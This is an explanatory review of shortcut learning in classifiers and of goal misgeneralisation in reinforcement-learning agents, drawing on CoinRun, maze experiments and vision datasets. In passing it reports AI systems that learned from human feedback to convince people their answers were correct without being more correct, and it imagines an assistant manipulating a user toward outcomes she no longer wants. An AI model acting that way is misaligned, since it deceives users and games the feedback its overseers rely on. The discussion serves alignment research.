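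This model had fewer weights than training examples, so the usual remedy of avoiding very large models would not have helped. A neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 similar examples with 100 inputs each, also stayed below 50 percent accuracy on the reversed data.

The result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models show almost no shortcut bias. But the inputs in their experiment consisted only of the two features, so a linear model had no separate noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

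### How large margins favour the shortcut

The margin of an example is the model's score multiplied by the label, $y f(x)$. It is positive if the answer is right and large if the model is confident. Written in terms of the margin, log-loss is

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can continue to lower it after the model gets every answer right. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so they have the most effect on further training. In the long run, a linear model approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

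To see why that classifier might prefer the shortcut, take 10 exceptions and 10,000 random inputs, with $B$ still at 10.

1. A weight of 1 on the perfect feature gives every example a margin of 1. The squared size of the weights is 1.
2. The shortcut's value is 10 or −10, so a weight of only 0.1 gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1. Its squared size is 0.01. But the exceptions get a margin of −1, and each needs 2 more.
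3. The random inputs can supply the difference. The model adds up the random patterns of the exceptions, each multiplied by its label, and uses the sum times a small number $\gamma$ as its weights. An exception's pattern matches itself, which raises its margin by about $10{,}000\,\gamma$. The patterns of other examples match the sum only by chance, so their margins move up or down by only about $316\,\gamma$.
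4. With $\gamma$ at 0.0002, every exception gains about 2 and the other examples change by about 0.06. The squared size of these weights is about 0.004.

The shortcut and the memorised noise together cost about 0.014, compared with 1 for the perfect feature alone. In general, with $k$ exceptions and $d$ inputs, the cost is roughly

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

plus a little to cover the chance variation. A classifier that relies mainly on the perfect feature could also use noise to keep its weights small, so the proof has to compare the best classifiers of both kinds.

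Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes a large enough training set in which exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples. It also assumes that the number of inputs is at least a constant times $k \log(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and that $B$ exceeds another constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. Under these conditions, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the perfect feature. Its accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50 percent.

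The proof's constants are so large (the first is more than five million) that a model with fewer inputs than examples would need over 100 million examples before the theorem covered even one exception. The 300-input experiment is therefore far outside the proven range. With about 100 exceptions and 298 random inputs, the rough formula even gives a value of 1.35, higher than the perfect feature's. The max-margin classifier may use a mixture of all the inputs with a lower value there, or training may have stopped well short of that classifier. The theorem does not fully explain the failure seen in the experiment.

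Changing the loss gives further evidence that margins play a role. Models trained with losses that stop rewarding ever larger margins reached perfect accuracy on the same kind of data, which would be hard to explain if the data or the number of weights were the whole cause.

### Data, model size or the preference for large margins

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) also studies tasks in which the intended feature identifies the label perfectly. If the input contains only that feature and the shortcut, each with two possible values, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however strongly it correlates with the label. The preference for large margins therefore does no harm in this simple case. For the classifier to use the shortcut, the data must differ from this case in some way, and the paper identifies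 two possibilities.

The first is a geometric skew. Fitting more examples by the intended feature takes larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues observed in pictures of digits and in CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Separating 150 animals by their looks is easier than separating 10,000, because the larger group includes more odd-looking cats. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for most examples and the intended feature only for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for all the data. If the shortcut's value is 1 or −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

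$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When $r$ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. When $r$ is close to 1, it is close to zero.

A statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Early on, all the examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the majority gives the shortcut a large weight. Later, the errors are small, so gradient descent takes very long to undo this. In the simple case with two features, the shortcut's influence relative to the intended feature's shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the relative influence reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total.

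To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every picture, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights separate the data, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

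The studies differ in several conditions at once:

| | Does the intended feature settle the label? | How the model fits the exceptions | What favours the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, linear theory | No, it is noisy | Noise peculiar to each example | Fewer examples to memorise |
| Puli and colleagues | Yes | Noise peculiar to each example | Smaller weights for the same margins |
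| Nagarajan and colleagues, geometric skew | Yes | The intended feature | Smaller weights for the same margins |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, statistical skew | Yes | The intended feature | Too little time to undo an early preference |

This comparison resolves much of the disagreement over model size, because Sagawa and colleagues' theory also relies on the max-margin classifier. Extra parameters make memorisation possible, the data determine how much memorisation each rule requires, and the preference for small weights favours the rule that requires less. However, Puli and colleagues' experiment contradicts the stronger claim that shortcut learning needs an overparameterised model or a shortcut that adds information.

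Bayat and colleagues found that a model without random inputs ends up using the core feature. This is also consistent with the statistical skew, because their theorem describes the classifier that minimises the loss, while the skew concerns how long gradient descent takes to approach such a classifier.

The effect of penalising large weights also depends on the conditions. It helped in Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted training, but in Puli and colleagues' linear task, accuracy on the reversed data reached only about 50 percent, and stronger penalties lowered it. The shortcut in that task has a large effect even with a small weight, so the penalty suppresses it last.

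Researchers still disagree about gradient starvation, the idea that learning an easy feature leaves too little error for the model to learn others. Puli and colleagues note that the theorem behind it assumes training examples that hardly resemble one another, whereas many examples in their linear task are very similar because they share the large shortcut. The remedy derived from the theorem still works on this task, which they attribute to the more even margins it produces. This counts against the theorem as an explanation of this task, though weak gradients may still matter in other tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is "no one unique mechanism", and the evidence supports them.

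### When memorising rare cases helps

Feldman argues that accurate learning can require memorisation, which seems to contradict much of this. In his model, each category contains many kinds of example, such as a bird species seen from a particular angle. A few kinds are common and very many are rare, so a training set contains numerous examples that are the only one of their kind. Some of these kinds will turn up again and others almost never will, but a learner can't tell which from one example. If it ignores all of them, it will also miss the kinds that do turn up again.

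In its simplest form, Feldman's result says that

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

where $\tau$ depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible one.

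The result assumes that the learner cannot work out an example's label from the other examples, and that fitting the example helps with others of its kind. A single hairless cat in the training set may meet both conditions. If the model learns to label that cat by its skin and build, it will probably do better on other hairless cats.

Mute cats do not meet the first assumption, because they look like the 4,900 cats that meow, and a model could recognise them from what it had learned about those. Fitting each mute cat by its cushion doesn't meet the second assumption, because it doesn't help the model recognise the next one. Feldman makes the related point that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm if many similar examples show what the label should be.

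Feldman's result and the studies of shortcuts are therefore about different kinds of rare example. It is less certain how many rare examples in ordinary datasets are like the hairless cat. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefits of memorisation may extend beyond those in Feldman's theory, because a model could combine what it memorised about several rare examples.

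Bayat and colleagues show that the same training procedure can produce both useful and harmful memorisation. They trained a model to fit a curve to points with small random errors, and gave it extra inputs unique to each point. When these inputs were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the random errors, so it still predicted new points well. When the inputs were ten times stronger, the model relied on them for much of the fit and learned the curve only partly. Training error was practically zero in both cases, so the difference showed only on points left out of training.

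## When the classifier learns by reward and can act

The meow machine acts on the animal before classifying it, which a photograph classifier cannot do. If the engineers want the machine to decide when to make the noise, they have to train it by reward.

Suppose the machine has a loudspeaker, a microphone and a camera. On each attempt it either startles the animal and listens, or stays quiet and looks. It then names the animal and receives a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) of always startling the animal is right 98.5 percent of the time almost from the beginning, because a few attempts are enough to link a meow with "cat". A policy of always looking is right only half the time at first, because the vision network is untrained, but with enough practice it could become nearly perfect.

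### The race between startling and looking

What follows is a calculation on this example, not an experiment. Let $s$ be the probability that the machine startles the animal, and $a$ the accuracy it has when it looks. The expected reward is

$$J = 0.985\,s + (1-s)\,a$$

The machine computes $s$ by applying the logistic function to a score $u$, so the slope of $J$ with respect to $u$ is $s(1-s)(0.985-a)$. This is about 0.12 when $s$ and $a$ both start at 0.5. Because the slope is positive while looking is less than 98.5 percent accurate, training keeps making startling more likely until looking reaches that accuracy.

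The machine's vision improves only on attempts in which it looks. Once the machine startles 99 percent of the animals, it looks in only one of every 100 attempts, and it looks even less often as startling works better.

Whether looking ever catches up depends on how fast vision learns. Let a second score determine the accuracy of looking by the same formula, and let $k$ be the size of its training steps relative to those of $u$. If the steps are small and follow the average gradient, the value of $u$ at the moment when looking reaches 98.5 percent satisfies

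$$u - e^{-u} + 1 = \frac{4.06}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, the probability of startling peaks at about 96 percent, and then looking replaces it. With $k = 0.1$, the probability of looking would have to fall to about 6 in a billion billion before it could rise, so in practice the machine would never look again. Finding a cat among thousands of pixels probably takes far more than ten times as much practice as hearing a loud sound, so the machine ends up startling instead of looking.

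Standard training has no such race, because each pass through the data shows the vision network every photograph with its label. A machine that acts produces part of its own data. Most cats are silent in a quiet room, so the meow is informative only because the machine startles them with its loudspeaker. If the loudspeaker broke, the machine would hear nothing from any cat and would label them all "not a cat".

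*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated a related effect called policy confounding. An agent (a system that chooses actions) saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once trained, the agent always took one path after green and another after purple, so its position revealed the colour and it could ignore the signal. When the researchers added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, its reward dropped because it could no longer choose the correct goal. The correlation between position and goal had come entirely from the agent's own habits. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure from the usual kind of distribution shift, because the agent meets an unfamiliar route through the same environment rather than a new environment.

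### Why mute cats pull so weakly

Reward also changes how much the machine learns from each exception after it has startled the animal. Let $z$ be the model's score for the correct label and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability it gives that label. Log-loss training raises $\log p$, and reward training raises $p$ itself. The slopes are

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p\,(1-p)$$

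*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same two factors. For a mute cat with $p = 0.02$, the slope is 0.98 under log-loss and 0.0196 under reward, so the cat's pull is 50 times weaker under reward. For a meowing cat with $p = 0.99$, the two slopes are almost equal. Across the 10,000 animals, the 150 exceptions account for half of the total pull under log-loss and less than 2 percent under reward.

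The extra factor $p$ arises because the machine has to give the right answer by chance before it can learn from it. It answers "cat" for a mute cat in one attempt out of 50. In REINFORCE, the simplest form of reward learning, the other 49 attempts receive no reward and leave the weights unchanged.

The gap widens during training because reward training pushes $p$, the probability of "cat" for silent animals, towards zero, while log-loss holds it at 2 percent. When $p$ has fallen to 0.001, a silent cat's training signal is 1,000 times weaker than under log-loss.

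*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents log-loss as another way to maximise accuracy, on the grounds that taking the logarithm does not change the best solution. This is true if the model can label every example correctly, but not if it cannot tell mute cats from other silent animals.

An experiment on ImageNet shows how much the factor can matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 50-layer network trained by REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with very many attempts per picture, while the same network trained with log-loss improved steadily. The paper proposes averaging the updates over only the successful attempts, instead of over all attempts. With 16 attempts per example, its formula would give a mute cat with $p = 0.02$ about 14 times the weight that plain reward does. GRPO, which developers often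 use to train language models, gives it about 7 times the plain-reward weight.

### What exploration changes

Exploration means trying actions that currently look worse. If the machine chose its answers by coin flip during training, it would answer "cat" for half of the mute cats and learn from each success. The factor $p$ would become a constant ½, and the average pull of a mute cat would rise from 0.0196 to 0.49. If the engineers made the machine look in at least a tenth of its attempts, its vision would keep improving until looking worked better than startling.

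Schaul and colleagues tested this in a task with two situations and two possible answers, where the network used one shared weight for both situations. When the network learned from reward, progress in one situation often stalled or reversed progress in the other, and the network went through a long plateau before it learned the neglected one. With eight situations, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the last. The effect disappeared when the network answered at random during training or when it learned from labels.

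Researchers usually encourage exploration with a bonus for keeping choices random. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) explains that a learner that maximises only expected reward tends to get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of its choice (a measure of randomness), the meow machine would still look about once in 130 attempts while its vision was untrained.

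However, exploration only helps training find the policy with the most reward, which may not be the intended one. If looking could be at most 98.0 percent accurate, like the looks rule in the accuracy comparison, a machine that explored thoroughly would still learn to startle animals.

### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as earning little reward in the new setting while acting as if maximising a different reward. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or moves at random.

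They make "as if" precise by comparing how well two hypotheses explain the agent's path, one that it is heading for some goal and the other that it is following a fixed program. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

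In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal. Their test is whether a little further tuning would make it do so.

A wrongly specified reward is a different fault, in which the agent does well by the reward it was given, but that reward leaves out or distorts something the designers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that learned from human feedback to convince people that their answers were correct, without giving more correct answers. More training on the same feedback would not fix this.

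The meow machine has a fault of each kind:

| Fault | Effect on the machine's reward | Kind of fault | What would count against it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses mute cats at the throat clinic | Falls from 98.5 to 74.5 percent of the maximum | A shortcut, and possibly goal misgeneralisation | More mute cats |
| It frightens the animals | None | Wrongly specified reward | A penalty for the noise |

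The missed cats do not result from a wrong reward, because the reward for naming animals is correct and the meow policy earns much less of it at the clinic. Whether they count as goal misgeneralisation depends on the definition. The machine still competently startles animals and listens for meows, which fits Langosco and colleagues' account if "find the animals that meow" fairly describes its goal. But if its vision never got any practice, it cannot recognise a mute cat, and by Shah and colleagues' extra condition this is a capability failure. A machine with well-trained vision that still relied on startling and listening would meet both definitions.

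The noise frightens the animals in training as much as at the clinic, and the reward ignores this. Suppose the engineers subtract a penalty $c$ for each noise. If looking can reach 98.0 percent accuracy, any penalty above 0.005 makes it the better policy in the end. Early in training, though, looking earns only 0.5, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.485 to stop the initial drift towards startling. With a penalty between these two values, training can still lead to startling even though the reward correctly favours looking in the end.

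### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, with a reward of 10 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

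The researchers also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When the share was 2 percent, agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and raising it helped further. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would.

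Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and ten random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and other random parts of training. An agent trained with the coin fixed at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it wherever it appeared in the test.

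A few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are not always enough to stop an agent from following the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games in which a mouse could follow either the intended goal or a proxy, such as the corner where the cheese usually lay. In two of the games, agents given standard reward training followed the proxy until about 10 percent of training levels distinguished it from the goal. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

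They also prove that levels distinguishing the goals can be too rare to rule out the proxy. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected reward, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is good enough to be the result. The meow rule fits this pattern because it is within 1.5 percentage points of perfect. The theorem shows only that training could produce the wrong policy. Which policy it does produce depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

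### Following an anti-expert

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that, unlike those in CoinRun, could detect that it was receiving no reward. It moved through a three-dimensional landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

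The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. Its past rewards were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore, but acting on that information had never been useful in training while a partner was present. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it did less harm.

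This case is stronger evidence than CoinRun in one respect, because another team had built and trained the agent for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other examples were designed to produce the failure, so those examples are little evidence of how often it happens by itself.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Experiments with more ambiguous goals show how hard it is to predict, or even describe, what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests it relied on colour rather than shape.

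Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that in the original experiment, shrinking the picture for the agent had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

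Their preferred explanation is the way computers store colour. A picture consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that finds the yellow line through the green channel will also respond to a green line, but one that uses the red channel will not. The channel an agent used varied with the random seed. Across agents, preference for a green line over a red one explained 56 percent of the variation in preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel accounts for much of that variation but not all of it.

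In another run of 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A designer who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference in another maze, where shape affected agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross. Some agents were trained in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. Each agent was then given a choice between the two objects in every possible pair from a set of 24. The agents chose fairly consistently, although they had never faced such choices in training. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted which object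 was chosen more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

The order of training also mattered, because agents kept some of their preference for the first goal's features after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the preference for that feature became stronger and the agent learned much less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

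Robots show related weaknesses outside such toy settings. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned four large robot-control models on demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, then scattered three to five irrelevant objects on the table. One model's success rate on a stacking task fell from 94 to 61 percent. Training it to attend to the relevant objects raised the rate to 88 percent. These models learned from demonstrations rather than reward. Their failures are evidence of shortcuts in systems that act, but not of goal misgeneralisation, because nothing suggests that the robots were competently pursuing another goal.

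### From classifiers to the goals of agents

Shah and colleagues treat shortcuts in image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralisation, for instance by describing a classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves as having the goal of detecting snow. If that is right, the many known shortcuts in classifiers are evidence about what more capable agents may come to pursue. The inference has these steps:

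1. Training data often fit several decision rules, and training often produces one that the designers did not intend.
2. Rewards leave the same kind of gap, because different goals can call for the same actions in every training situation.
3. Agents consist of the same kinds of network as classifiers and learn by similar gradient methods, so they should also favour features that are easy to extract.
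4. A sufficiently capable agent chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and favouring some outcomes over others.
5. The features that mark an outcome as favourable can themselves be shortcuts.
6. In new situations, such an agent would skilfully bring about outcomes that its designers did not want.

The experiments with coins and mazes support steps 2 and 3 fairly directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the gap in step 2 and calls it goal-environment ambiguity. The argument depends most on steps 4 and 5, which have the least evidence.

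### Does a classifier have anything like a goal?

One objection is that a classifier only maps pictures to labels. It does not compare possible futures or look for another way to reach a goal when the first one fails, so we may learn nothing from its mistakes about systems that do.

Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not there is a goal inside the network. This definition makes the classifier and the agent comparable, but it also weakens the conclusion. If "the goal of detecting snow" only describes which label the classifier gives each picture, it does not imply that the classifier would act to bring about snow.

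Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a more demanding definition, under which a system plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses these predictions to reach the outcomes it favours. They say it is an open question how far existing networks do this, though they cite evidence of implicit planning in simple games and navigation tasks.

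Their definition also explains why the difference matters. An agent may have one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions usually make the agent better at its task, but if the scoring relies on a shortcut, they make it better at pursuing the wrong thing. While a classifier that relies on meows to identify cats would only mislabel mute cats, an agent that scores outcomes by meows could use better predictions to find more effective ways of making cats meow.

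The existing experiments give mixed evidence on whether trained agents have such goals. The consistent choices that Brown and Young found suggest something more orderly than a set of reflexes. However, Langosco and colleagues separately examined a CoinRun agent's policy, which picks actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The policy and critic had learned different proxies, so the agent did not have a single goal. The objection therefore defeats a direct inference from classifiers to planning agents, but not the more modest inference about which features the agents will rely on.

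### Would richer training remove the ambiguity?

A second objection is that these agents failed because their training was artificially narrow. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the failure in CoinRun, and developers train capable systems on far more varied tasks.

This is convincing where the designers know what to vary. Shah and colleagues give another example, in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because monsters had been present in nearly all of their training. Agents trained for 100 steps also experienced the period without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples.

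Designers struggle to anticipate every variation. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that designers have failed to include the right variety even for image classification. Rare situations may also have too little effect on training, as in the mazes where 1 percent was not enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find the informative levels automatically. They trained agents on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. In theory, an agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels. Their strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games even when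 only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. With estimated regret, the method did worse than standard training in one game. It also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels and a way to generate those levels, so it reduces but does not remove the need to guess which variations matter.

### Could a capable model work out what people meant?

The third objection is that the agents above knew nothing about their designers. A system that has learned from a lot of human text may understand that people who ask for cats want mute cats included, and could act on this.

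Shah and colleagues tested an early version of this idea with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues that required asking for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression such as $x + y - 3$. Given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?", although the instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher is much less capable than current models, so this is weak evidence about what they would do.

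A stronger reply is that an agent can understand an intention without acting on it. The agent that followed the anti-expert could see its penalties but did not use them. Shah and colleagues also imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings. Even if it knew that the user now preferred video calls, it might try to persuade her to meet at a restaurant, using its knowledge of her wishes to do so.

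Even training labels that are always correct do not determine what a system learns to predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that could learn from such labels to give the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. These differ only where the engineer would be wrong. A system that understood people very well would be able to do either.

The work on availability shows that networks favour features that are easy to extract, and this could help when a model has been trained on human text. Such a model may already represent what people mean in an easily extracted form, so further training could favour the intended goal for the same reason that training from scratch favours a shortcut. But the model also represents what people will approve of, which predicts reward at least as well whenever people judge its answers. To separate the two, training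 would need cases in which people approve of a wrong answer but the reward still marks it as wrong.

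## Shortcuts found in trained vision models

Many of the image classifiers found to use shortcuts were trained on ordinary photographs and X-rays in which nobody had planted one, whereas most of the agents that pursued the wrong goal did so in games and mazes built for the purpose. Some of these classifiers relied on real correlations, such as the link between an animal and its habitat. Others relied on traces of how people had collected or processed the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that papers often call both kinds of behaviour "Clever Hans", after the horse.

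### Animals and their surroundings

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when heat or movement sets them off. They would like to train a classifier on pictures from a few cameras and use it at new ones. But all pictures from one camera have almost the same background, and each place has its own mix of species, so the background is a good clue to which animal is likely.

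Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how such a classifier performs in a new place. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 categories such as coyote, bobcat and bird. They further trained an ImageNet-trained network on pictures taken by ten of the cameras on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, which is close to an in-distribution test, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

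| | Error at the training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled in both cases, although the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. To reach the same performance on a category, the network needed about 500 training pictures of it when tested at the old locations and about 10,000 when tested at new ones. Adding more pictures from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In a supplementary run with cropped pictures, using all the training pictures instead of a quarter of them raised it from 80.6 to 83.4 percent.

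The experiment shows that the classifier depended on something specific to its training locations, but not how much of this was the background. Cropping out most of the scenery cut the gap between old and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that scenery accounts for part of it. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture. A new location also changes the lighting, the animal's distance from the camera and sometimes the type of camera, since some of these cameras use infrared at night and others a white flash.

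Beery and colleagues also trained networks to draw a box around each animal. Finding an animal this way depended much less on location than naming it did. The networks' results on a standard score fell from about 77 percent at the old locations to about 71 percent at the new ones. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers used the most confident result from each burst of up to five pictures.

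"Recognition in Terra Incognita" illustrates shortcut learning with three photographs of cows given to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. Clarifai gave the label "cow" a probability of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, but the failure occurred in a working product rather than a model built to demonstrate it.

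Newer models have similar problems. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures and can compare a photograph with a written description of any category. They added a small component and trained it on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. The system labelled 84.8 percent of the African pictures correctly, but only 16.2 percent of the American pictures that Beery and colleagues had collected.

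This test is harder than the 2018 one because the species differ as well as the scenery. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from unfamiliar animals rather than shortcuts. Santamaria and colleagues attribute part of it to changes in background, lighting and environment. In support, they report that a system that also uses a written description of each animal's appearance is more accurate on the American pictures. Such descriptions should vary less from place to place than the pixels do.

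### The photographer's tag

The most often repeated story about a shortcut has no documented source and is best treated as a legend. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and the network does perfectly on test photographs but fails in the field. Somebody then realises that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Researchers have since documented real cases that resemble the story.

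*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture. It was among the best methods of its time at recognising horses. But when the researchers mapped which pixels had contributed most to its answers, they found that in some horse pictures those pixels were in the lower left corner, over a small line of text naming the photograph's source.

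About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that category. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the makers of the dataset had gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. Few people look through all the pictures in a dataset of this size, so the tag had gone unnoticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than a map of important pixels, because only the tag changed.

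Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues. The researchers grouped its pixel maps and found that it sometimes relied on the horse and its rider, sometimes on the tag, and sometimes on the wooden hurdles and other equipment at riding events. A classifier can therefore use the intended feature for some pictures of a category and a shortcut for others.

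The second classifier was a deep neural network, and removing the tag from a horse picture left its answer almost unchanged. But it had learned a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. Aeroplane pictures tend to have sky at the edges, so this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers.

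The aeroplane shortcut came partly from the photographs and partly from a technical step in preparing them, which a person checking the original collection would not see. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the pixel maps by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Shortcuts matter more in medicine, where marks like the tag on a horse picture can make a system look ready for use when it is not. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from a network in Indiana.

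The hospital is therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a network can easily identify it from an X-ray. A network trained to do this was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones.

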